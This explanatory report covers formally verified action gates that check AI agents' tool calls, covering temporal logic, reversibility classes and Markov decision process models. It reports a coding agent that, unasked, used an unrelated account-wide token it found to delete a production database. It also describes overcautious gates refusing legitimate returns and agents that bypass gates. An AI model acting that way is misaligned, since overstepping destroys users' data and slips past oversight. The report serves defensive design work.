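# Formally verified action gating for AI agents

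## What an action gate is and the formal ideas it uses

An action gate is software that stands between an AI agent and its tools and decides whether each operation the agent proposes may run. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with operations such as reading files, running shell commands, sending email, moving money and deleting storage. Some of these operations can't be undone, so the gate has to decide before they run. Commercial gates already exist. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against written policies before allowing or denying access. Formal verification adds rules written in a logic with an exact meaning. It often also adds a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings, so that a program can check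 the rules against the model before anything runs.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the language model assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

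The model outputs only text, and nothing in the outside world changes until the surrounding software executes the requested call. The gate sits between the request and its execution. The model can choose each call after reading the result of the last one, so there may be no complete plan to check in advance.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a gate of this kind, ContrAgent. If an agent proposes a refund before anyone has approved it, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a short message naming the missing step, and the agent can then try again. To decide whether to block a call, ContrAgent checks the trace, which is the ordered record of tool calls, arguments and results in one run. It needs the trace because a single call rarely shows whether it is harmful. For example, a deletion call can look the same whether or not someone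 approved it.

### Instructions, judges and specifications

The easiest way to impose a rule such as "no refund before approval" is to write it in the prompt. The model usually complies, but this relies on the same model whose errors the rule is meant to catch.

A second model can judge actions instead. On several subscription plans, Anthropic's coding agent uses a classifier to check each tool call in place of a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may let some risky actions through and may occasionally block benign ones. The security firm Backslash Security cites Anthropic's figures of a 17% miss rate on real cases where the agent overstepped the user's intent and a 0.4% false-alarm rate.

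A formal gate uses deterministic code to evaluate a specification, which is its rule written in a formal language. The same trace therefore always yields the same verdict.

Xiao and colleagues compared the three on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains such as banking and healthcare. The operating procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. Success below is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that ended in a correct refusal or block.

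| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The judge blocked nearly every action it should have blocked, but also most of those it should have allowed. Prompting had a milder version of the same problem, which worsened as the number of constraints grew. On tasks with ten or more constraints, success under prompting fell to 18%. With a smaller model, safety under prompting dropped from 94% to 45%, while the gate's stayed at 98%.

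These numbers make the gate look somewhat better than it is. SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of constraints. The authors compiled their specifications from these graphs, so the gate started with rules that closely matched the scoring. Few organisations have rules written out this explicitly. The models tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version) are well behind current ones, which would probably follow a long prompt better. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. Anthropic's 0.4% suggests that a carefully tuned judge can over-block far less than this one did, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

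Judges still have one advantage, since they can weigh matters that no formula covers, such as whether an email is defamatory or a deletion fits what the user meant. But their decisions come with no proof of correctness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, classifies model-based judging as a method that scales well but gives no formal guarantee.

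### States, strategies and Markov chains

To prove anything about an agent in advance, one needs a model of what can happen. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a storage volume named "staging", a scratch copy for tests. The name may be wrong, and the volume may hold production data that customers rely on. A very small model of this has three states, a state being a description of everything the model keeps track of at one moment:

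- *waiting*: the volume is still there;
- *done*: the scratch copy is gone and production is intact;
- *lost*: the production data is gone.

In *waiting* the agent has two actions. "Delete now" leads to *done* with probability 0.9 and to *lost* with probability 0.1. "Ask an operator" leads to *done* with probability 0.5, because the operator finds the right volume and removes it, and otherwise leaves the agent in *waiting* with no reply. Nothing further happens in *done* or *lost*. (All the numbers are invented.)

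This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues define one in *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* as a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and each action available there. An MDP doesn't assign probabilities to the agent's choice of action, so the three-state model doesn't specify how likely the agent is to pick "delete now". This suits a language model, whose choices are the hardest part to predict.

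A strategy fills that gap by choosing the actions, possibly at random and possibly based on what has happened so far. (Much of the literature calls it a policy, but here that word could be confused with company policies.) Once a strategy is fixed, only chance is left to determine what happens, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. An agent that always deletes immediately reaches *lost* with probability 0.1. One that always asks never reaches *lost*, and eventually reaches *done* with probability 1. An agent that asks once and deletes if it gets no answer ends in *lost* with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This last agent has to remember whether it has already asked, so its Markov chain contains two copies of *waiting*, one before the question and one after.

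A gate restricts the agent's choices. If it forbids "delete now" in *waiting*, every strategy still available to the agent avoids *lost*, whatever the language model outputs.

### Four temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating what must hold along a sequence of events. It combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the production data is gone", with operators about time. PRISM's *Property Specification*, a manual page for a widely used probabilistic model checker, defines three of the operators needed here.

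"Always" (written G) requires a statement to hold at every step, as in "the production data always exists." "Eventually" (F) requires it to hold at some step, as in "the agent eventually reports back to the user." "Until" (U) joins two statements and requires the first to hold at every step before the second comes true, as in "the volume stays read-only until an operator confirms." U also requires the second statement to come true at some step, which ordinary English leaves open, so a sequence without a confirmation violates the formula. A weaker version, W, drops this second requirement.

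"Once in the past" holds now if a statement holds now or held at some earlier step. For example, it can express that a deletion has been approved. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues show how easy it is to get the direction wrong in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In their example, a robot in a decontaminated room must have obtained an entry permit beforehand. Replacing "once" with "eventually", which looks forward, gives a formula that looks almost the same but lets the robot enter first and get the permit later. The same mistake in a rule for deletions would accept an approval that arrives after the data is gone.

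*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the operator to recorded agent runs. Its rule for destructive operations requires that whenever an agent takes a destructive action on an object, an approval for that object exists at some point in the past. One recorded run consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a deletion. The monitor, a program that follows the trace and reports violations, reports none because the confirmation precedes the deletion. In another run, the agent exports data without a recorded approval, and the monitor flags it under the matching rule for exports.

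Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can put a bound on the probability of a sequence, which LTL cannot do. In PRISM's notation, P<0.01 [ F "lost" ] requires that the probability of ever reaching *lost* be below 1%. On an MDP, the bound must hold under every strategy. The three-state model fails because one strategy reaches *lost* with probability 0.1. The Markov chain for the agent that always asks meets the bound.

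### Safety and liveness

Requirements over time come in two basic kinds, safety and liveness, and a gate can do much more to enforce safety. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define it precisely: any run that violates the property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so any partial run can still be extended to satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the volume stays read-only until an operator confirms" requires that no write come before the confirmation (safety) and that the confirmation eventually come (liveness).

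A violation of a safety property has a definite first step, and a gate can refuse that step if it is a tool call. A gate can't enforce "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" by refusing a call, because no single call violates the rule. ContrAgent handles such a rule by reminding the agent of the open obligation and recording a failure if the session ends without the confirmation.

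An agent that never does anything satisfies the rule "never delete production data", so safety figures alone prove little. Dantas and colleagues' main measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without a violation.

### What a model checker takes in and gives out

A model checker takes a finite model and a specification and checks whether every behaviour of the model meets the specification. If one does not, it returns a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in the violation. It may run out of memory before reaching an answer. Unlike testing, which samples behaviours, model checking covers all of them, including those nobody would think to try.

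Katoen's (2007) lecture *Introduction* describes three processes that share a number x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, another subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the last resets x to 0 when it equals 200. A model checker finds a run in which x becomes −1, although the tests seem to keep it between 0 and 200. In that run, the subtracting process checks that x is above 0 while x is 200, but the reset process sets x to 0 before the subtraction happens. Katoen fixes this by making each test and its update a single step that nothing can interrupt. A gate has the same flaw if it approves a call based on facts that change before the call runs.

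In the three-state model, the counterexample to the specification "never *lost*" is a single step from *waiting* to *lost* by the action "delete now". With a PCTL bound, the checker can also return the worst probability over all strategies, which is 0.1 here. It computes these probabilities by solving equations that link each state's probability to those of its successors. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen note in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* that the check also produces an optimal strategy.

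### Three moments of checking, and the condition on every guarantee

Checking can take place before deployment, before the first action of a plan, or before each call. Before deployment, engineers have hours to run a model checker on an MDP of the whole situation and search the specifications for contradictions, but they do not yet have a particular task to check. If an agent commits to a complete plan, a checker can examine all of it and reject it before the agent acts. Checking before each call needs no plan and fits the loop that agents actually run. However, it cannot examine actions the agent has not yet generated, so it may allow several harmless steps that leave the agent with no permitted way to finish the task.

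Dantas and colleagues group the two earlier moments as pre-execution. Of their 38 studies, 15 fall in this group and 8 check at run time. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow specified beforehand. Another 6 studies examine the trace after the run, which helps with audits but comes too late to prevent harm.

Whenever the check happens, the specification is guaranteed to hold only if the model is right and the gate sees every action. Both conditions can fail in ordinary ways. In the three-state model, "always ask" never reaches *lost*, but only because the model leaves out operators who misread the volume's name. If the model includes them, the probability of reaching *lost* is no longer zero, even though the logic contains no error. A gate that only follows the trace doesn't require probabilities, but it still depends on an accurate record and a correct list of destructive tools. Kekatos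 and colleagues ran five rules of the "approval once in the past" type over recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules could respond only to the type of action, and they fired on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

AWS states that its enforcement applies to tool traffic that passes through its gateway, so it does not cover actions that bypass the gateway. Bolin notes a similar limit in Codex, whose sandbox confines the built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers are left to enforce their own limits.

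Xiao and colleagues write the condition into the specification itself. Each of their contracts pairs an assumption about the environment, such as that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, with a guarantee about the agent, such as that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If a contract is read as a plain logical implication, a false assumption makes it true whatever the agent does. ContrAgent therefore tracks the assumption separately and blocks the action if the assumption has definitely failed or the agent breaks the guarantee. This works for assumptions that the gate can observe at the tool interface.

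## Deciding which operations count as irreversible

A rule about irreversible operations can only be effective if it covers the right operations. An operation's name is a poor guide to whether the rule should cover it, as a deletion in April 2026 showed.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, although nobody had asked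 it to delete anything.

The deletion required an API token, a string that proves to Railway's servers that a request comes from an authorised account. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it permitted every other operation in the account as well. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and confirms the account-wide access. Railway did offer narrower tokens, according to Abdelwahab, but its process for creating one didn't make it obvious which to pick. (Crane maintains that no such choice existed.)

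The agent then sent a single "volumeDelete" request with a volume's identifier. Railway's server executed it immediately, without asking for confirmation, and deleted the volume that held the production data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, though this one fits the request it sent.

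The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and its customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite copies in case it loses a data centre, in addition to the backups that customers configure. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that the restoration was apparently complete.

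### One operation, several outcomes

Railway customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, the forum user antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the API in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, so customers can now undo the same request.

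The offsite copies don't help with every kind of loss. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. A reply pointed out that this was a very different case, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume. denseflux, in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, describes an agent that connected a new application to the production database and overwrote it. The customer had no backups in their plan and received an automated reply refusing restoration. Backups may also restore only some of the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that this happened after an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment.

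A gate has to classify a call before the call runs, so it can treat the call as reversible only if its operator knows that recovery is available. On 24 April, Railway's documentation described the API deletion as permanent, so a gate should have treated it as irreversible, even though the data eventually came back.

The tool's name wouldn't have helped either. The agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose shell command for web requests, so a gate that looked up tools by name would have found only "run a shell command".

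### Five classes and a default gate

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes according to what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal can write back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
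| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials or availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction and the like | Never act autonomously |

The principal is the person or account on whose authority the agent acts. Class R1 requires that the principal be able to restore the full earlier state without anyone else's help. Even if an audit log records every old value, it may not let anyone write those values back.

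By these criteria, the PocketOS deletion was R4 according to the documentation at the time, but R3 in hindsight because recovery required Railway's staff. With today's 48-hour undo, deleting the data might by itself qualify as R1. But deleting a live production volume also takes the service offline, and changes to availability count as R3.

The software classifies a call by looking up the tool in a registry, which gives each tool a base class set by its broadest effect. It then checks the call's arguments against a list of rules. The first rule that matches can lower the class for a narrowly defined form of the call, such as previewing a file edit without saving it. Each rule must positively identify a safe form. A database query that starts with SELECT isn't necessarily read-only, for example, because it may call a function that changes data. If a tool has no registry entry, the software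 can use the developer's annotations, provided the operator trusts their source. Otherwise the call gets R4. An operator can lower a class for a particular deployment by recording a reason, except when the call is a disclosure.

The default gate requests approval for R2, R3 and R4. It makes no decision for R0 and R1, which leaves the agent's existing permissions in force.

The annotations belong to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers can use them to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes and compared the result with their registry of 536 tools. The two classifications differed for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable annotations. The translation never produced class R2, because no mark indicates that a further action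 could compensate for the damage. A gate using the annotations would have skipped approval for 20 tools that require it under the registry, including ten that are marked read-only but that the registry puts in R4. It would also have required approval for 41 tools that don't need it under the registry.

The registry's ratings are not definitive, though. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the registry's. Another 67 were higher and six were lower, so the registry may well be too lenient. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have observed the change, which a tool's description rarely makes clear.

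The default gate would also interrupt people often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on AgentDojo and on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The version of the gate they tested, which also tracks whether the agent has read data it could leak, would have paused 1,904 times over 1,209 harmless runs. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. A cruder gate that only separates reading from writing would have paused 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of pauses.

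The authors could identify the harmful action in 29 attack runs. The finer gate would have stopped all 29, and the crude gate would have stopped 18. The finer gate would have stopped the other 11 only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible way for data to leak out.

### When the undo itself does damage

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of the recoveries in their registry work. They classify a commit in Git, the version-control system, as R1 because a documented command undoes it. In ordinary cases the command restored everything they measured. But when the commit had completed a merge, the command didn't restore Git's record that the merge was in progress. And when a colleague had since made another commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

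Changes that other people made after the agent acted also made undoing its actions difficult in other cases. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased every edit made since the copy was saved. Merging the versions preserved a later edit to a separate paragraph, but when the agent's edit and the later one touched the same line, the procedure had to leave the file unchanged and the decision to a person. In a database, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added afterwards. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the starting and final states would have passed.

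Even closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and the type of text field. In tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a rich editor (one with formatting buttons). The tests used only a handful of prepared cases, so they show that such losses happen but not how often.

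### Searching for an inverse operation

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a search instead of a fixed class of operations. Its gate allows a call that changes data only if it can find a sequence of further calls that would undo the change.

First, a person who knows the domain writes down how each such tool relates to possible inverses. There are five relations:

- T1: another tool exactly reverses the effect;
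- T2: the effect is reversible while a stated condition holds;
- T3: another tool compensates for it at some loss, such as a cancellation fee;
- T4: the call uses something up for good;
- T5: the call has an effect outside the system.

Before each call, POLAR reads the current state of the database and works backwards from the proposed call, collecting inverse steps. A step is admissible if the relation behind it fits the current state and nobody has revoked or disputed that relation. Relations drafted by a language model don't count until a person promotes them.

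Each admissible step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. For T1 the score is *w*, the curator's confidence in the relation. For T2 it is *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For T3 it is *w* × (1 − loss). T4 and T5 always score 0. The whole sequence π is worth as much as its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the curator's confidence is 0.9 and the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.1. Cancelling then scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, which just passes. If the plan also includes a step with an outside effect, the score drops to 0.

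Kang and colleagues tested six small and mid-sized models on the three domains of τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table gives the mean task reward without a gate and with POLAR.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
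| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

POLAR helped the four weaker agents with airline bookings and hurt the two stronger ones. It lowered reward in retail for every agent except Llama.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. The airline domain has no exact inverses, so POLAR restricted to T1 blocked nearly every change to a booking. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 it gained with the full set of relations in the same series of tests. Perhaps these agents change bookings wrongly so often that changing nothing scores better.

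The retail losses probably come from POLAR refusing legitimate requests. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to process returns of delivered orders, because a return has an effect outside the system. POLAR can also wrongly allow a call if the curator has recorded an inverse but forgotten to record an outside effect. It doesn't simulate the state after the call or test the inverse, so it would miss failures like the ones in the Git tests.

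### Snapshots before destructive calls

A gate can also create a way to undo an operation rather than rely on an existing one. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system with a component called Chronicle. Before the system overwrites or deletes a file or modifies a configuration, Chronicle saves the complete contents and metadata, along with the time and the action that triggered the copy. A user can later restore the saved state with a rollback command. The agent's process can't alter the snapshots, which avoids one weakness of the PocketOS backups, which a single request removed along with the data.

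By default, Chronicle keeps at most 100 snapshots, for up to 30 days. An agent that makes hundreds of calls in a turn could exceed the 100-snapshot limit before anyone notices a mistake. Fokou tested how well the system blocks attacks, how often it raises false alarms and how much delay it adds, but not how often a rollback succeeds.

Waghmare and Sufi lower a file edit to R1 if the system confirms a snapshot before the edit runs. If the snapshot fails, the call keeps its original class. In their replay, this removed 15 approval requests. Only one came from a harmless run, and the other 14 came from runs under attack, where a pause might have been useful.

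Snapshots can't undo effects that leave the system, as Fokou acknowledges. Restoring a mailbox to its state before an email went out removes the sender's copy but not the recipient's. Similarly, restoring a snapshot doesn't return a payment, because the money is now in an account that the snapshot doesn't cover. A refund is a new transaction that may involve fees or require the recipient's consent, so it belongs in R2 at best. Rolling back the payer's records can make things worse by erasing the payment from the ledger, after which the agent may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that keeps a record of irreversible effects across restorations to constrain retries. For external actions that can't be undone, Fokou recommends a fixed rule requiring human approval.

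### Adding up small steps

An agent can do lasting damage through a series of calls that each look minor. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for this problem, in a framework written for military agents. Each call *a* gets a score ι(*a*) from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent's consumption after *t* calls is the sum:

I(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

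When I(*t*) reaches the budget, the agent has to pause until a human re-authorises it. A spending cap works the same way, with amounts of money in place of scores.

Take a budget of 1 and three calls by an agent that is cleaning up storage (the scores are invented):

| Call | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume's old snapshots | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Turn off its scheduled backups | 0.2 | 0.5 |
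| Delete the volume | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The third call takes the total over the budget. But Sahoo's formula adds up calls that have already run, so if we read it literally, the pause comes after the volume is gone. A gate should add the proposed call's score before the call runs, and stop the call if the new total would reach the budget.

A sum of fixed scores also doesn't account for how one call changes the reversibility of the next. In the example, someone could undo the deletion of the volume while the snapshots are in place, so 0.6 may be too high. After the first two calls, nobody can undo it, so the score should be 1.

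A large budget can also let a single disastrous action through. Sahoo's worked scenario gives each surveillance drone a budget of 5, so a drone could take four completely irreversible actions before reaching the limit. POLAR's minimum, by contrast, catches a single irreversible step but doesn't add up small losses over a session. A gate could combine the two by requiring approval for any call that scores 1 and keeping a budget for the rest. Someone would still have to choose the scores, and Sahoo lists calibrating them as an open problem.

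### Why severity and authorisation need their own rules

The agent that is about to delete a volume named "staging" may really be deleting production. If neither volume has a backup, deleting the scratch copy is as irreversible as deleting the customers' data, and both calls get R4. They differ in severity, or how much the loss of the data matters. A compensable action can also be severe. A company can refund a mistaken charge of several thousand euros on Monday, but the customer may have been unable to pay the rent over the weekend. Waghmare and Sufi therefore reject using reversibility as a substitute for limits on severity.

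Authorisation is separate from reversibility. A customer who returns a delivered order wants the irreversible effect and is usually entitled to it, which is why POLAR's refusals were so harmful in retail. In the PocketOS case, Railway's server accepted a valid token, but nobody had asked for the deletion, so it would have been unauthorised even if it could have been fully undone.

A gate that guards a staging volume needs at least three facts before it allows a deletion: whether a usable copy exists outside the volume, whether customers depend on the data, and whether someone approved deleting that particular volume. An approval for "staging" doesn't establish the third if the identifier in the call points to production.

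## Turning the agent and its surroundings into a Markov decision process

The three-state model of the staging volume leaves out approvals and any way for the agent to find out which volume the name refers to. A model that a gate can rely on needs such details, but each one multiplies the number of states a model checker has to examine.

### Choosing what the state records

The state has to record everything a rule mentions and everything that changes the probability of a later outcome. For an agent that manages storage and can spend money, that might mean four variables:

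| Variable | Values | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | no backup, backed up, deleted | Back up a volume before deleting it |
| Environment | staging, production, unknown | Never delete production data |
| Approval | given for this volume, not given | Delete only what someone has approved |
| Money spent | €0 to €1,000 in steps of €100 | Spend at most €1,000 per session |

The first three variables have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations for one volume and 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, for ten. Real models also grow quickly. When Giaquinta and colleagues enlarged a modelled drone's search area from 16 to 24 cells and increased its battery capacity to match, the number of states rose from 403,298 to 64.5 million.

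If the rules treat each volume separately, engineers can check a model of a single volume and apply the result to all ten. The risks still add up, so a 1% risk per volume can mean up to 10% overall. A shared spending limit makes the volumes depend on each other, so the model also has to track total spending. Tracking it in cents would take 100,001 values, compared with 11 in the table. With only 11 values, the model has to round every payment up to avoid understating the total, so ten payments of €1 would exhaust the limit.

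*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a state records enough. Two histories may share a state only if the same continuations are valid after both. Suppose the state has a single flag for "someone approved a deletion". Approving deletion of the scratch copy and approving deletion of the production volume would lead to the same state, although deleting production is valid only after the second approval, so each volume needs its own flag. Since nobody can compare all continuations by hand, the paper also gives a sufficient condition that only requires looking one step ahead. If two histories share a state, every action must take them to the same next state, and if both histories end the run, either both must be acceptable or neither.

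Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, use a more practical version of this test. They turn routine agent workflows, such as telephone support, into MDPs, and suggest splitting a state if the conversations in it keep needing different moves. Two states that never need different moves can be merged. Their method requires the designer to list the agent's moves, observe the outcomes that matter, and use a finite number of states to distinguish situations that need different moves. An agent that deletes volumes through a fixed API may meet these conditions, but one that writes and runs arbitrary programs probably won't.

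Software also has to read the state from messages and tool results. In Vatsa and Eiers's support workflow, simple rules identified the kind of problem in 1,717 of 1,721 conversations, but their per-turn accuracy in detecting whether the problem was fixed was only 95.7%. A gate should therefore get its facts from the relevant systems where possible, rather than from the conversation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a gate that does this through a "state-projection map", a set of functions that fetch the relevant parts of a tool's current state.

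### Mapping tool calls to abstract actions

An abstract action stands for all the tool calls that have the same effect on the state variables. A Railway customer can delete a volume through the dashboard, the API or a curl command, but the model needs only one "delete" action. The gate needs code that translates each tool call into its abstract action. The code parses the call, works out the operation and the target's identifier, and looks up what the state records about that target.

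*ToolGate* (2026) describes one way to write down the translation. Each tool has a contract with a precondition, which the state must meet before the call, and a postcondition, which the result must meet before it updates the state. For a volume deletion, the precondition could be that the volume exists and that someone has approved deleting it. The update would then mark the volume as deleted. Such a contract contains most of what an MDP needs for one action, lacking only the probabilities of different outcomes.

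Some calls are too complicated to translate. A shell script may delete a volume on its fortieth line, or download another script that does. The gate can refuse such calls, or the model can include an "unknown" action with the worst effect that any available call could have. Both options will block harmless scripts. Translating the script as "read a file" because its first line reads one would be much worse, since the checker would prove properties of a model in which the deletion never happens.

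### The staging volume as a model

The running example now includes a check. The example is still invented, and the numbers below replace the earlier ones. A user asks the agent to delete the volume named "staging". With probability 0.05, the name refers to the production volume. The agent can check what the volume is, delete it, or stop. The check wrongly reports "staging" for a production volume with probability 0.1 and is always right for a staging volume.

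A state consists of four facts:

- the target: staging or production;
- the number of "staging" reports so far: 0, 1, or 2 or more;
- whether any check has ever reported "production";
- whether the agent has deleted the volume.

While the volume exists, the actions work as follows:

| Action | Target is staging | Target is production |
|---|---|---|
| Check | One more "staging" report | "Production" report with probability 0.9; one more "staging" report with probability 0.1 |
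| Delete | Scratch copy gone | Production data gone |
| Stop | No change | No change |

After a deletion, the only action left is "stop". An agent that has finished keeps choosing "stop", so the state doesn't need a fifth fact to mark the end of the run.

The four facts have 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, but six of them can't occur, because a staging volume never produces a "production" report. A start state, from which one random step fixes the target, brings the total to 19. In PRISM's language, the designer writes each action as a guarded command: a condition, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. With *t* for the target (1 means production), *n* for the number of "staging" reports, *r* for an earlier "production" report and *d* for deletion, the check of a production volume is:

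`[check] t=1 & d=0 -> 0.9 : (r'=1) + 0.1 : (n'=min(n+1,2));`

The third fact covers any earlier report, not just the latest one, because an agent might repeat the check until it gets the answer it needs to finish its task. If the agent keeps checking a production volume, a report will eventually say "staging" by mistake.

### Assigning the probabilities

A model checker takes the 0.05 and 0.1 as given. Such numbers can come from expert judgement, simulations (as in Giaquinta and colleagues' drone models) or counts in recorded runs.

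The model also assumes that each check errs independently of the others, so the probability of two wrong reports in a row for a production volume is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if the check reads a label that someone attached to the wrong volume, it will repeat its mistake every time, and the probability of two wrong reports is 0.1. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on the probability of a violation when detectors sometimes fail, and these bounds hold however the failures are correlated. For two checks that bound is 0.1, so a second "staging" report would add nothing to the guarantee.

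If the probability of some outcome is unknown, the designer can leave the outcome open as a choice, just like the agent's own choices. This works for a worst-case bound. But if the checker is searching for a good strategy, it will also pick the environment behaviour that best suits the agent, because an MDP has only one kind of choice. Giaquinta and colleagues initially left the duration of the drone's actions open in this way, but removed those choices when they began searching for optimal controllers. A stochastic game, in which agent and environment are separate players, would have kept the choices apart, but the available software couldn't handle models of that size.

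### Leaving the language model free to choose

The simplest approach is to leave the language model out of the Markov decision process and have the checker consider every strategy. A bound that holds for every strategy also holds for the current model, its successor, and an agent following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, as long as each takes only the listed actions.

Such a bound also covers agents that act at random or remember everything. Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that for properties like "eventually" and "until", some strategy without memory or randomness attains the maximum probability over all strategies. This is because the state fixes the probabilities of everything that can follow, so one action in each state is at least as bad as the others, however the agent got there. A strategy that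 always picks that action reaches a probability at least as high as any strategy that remembers more.

The drawback of the free-choice model is its pessimism. Without a gate, the worst strategy in the running example deletes the volume at once, which is obvious without a model checker. The model becomes useful when the designer wants to know which actions a gate must remove to bring the worst case below a limit.

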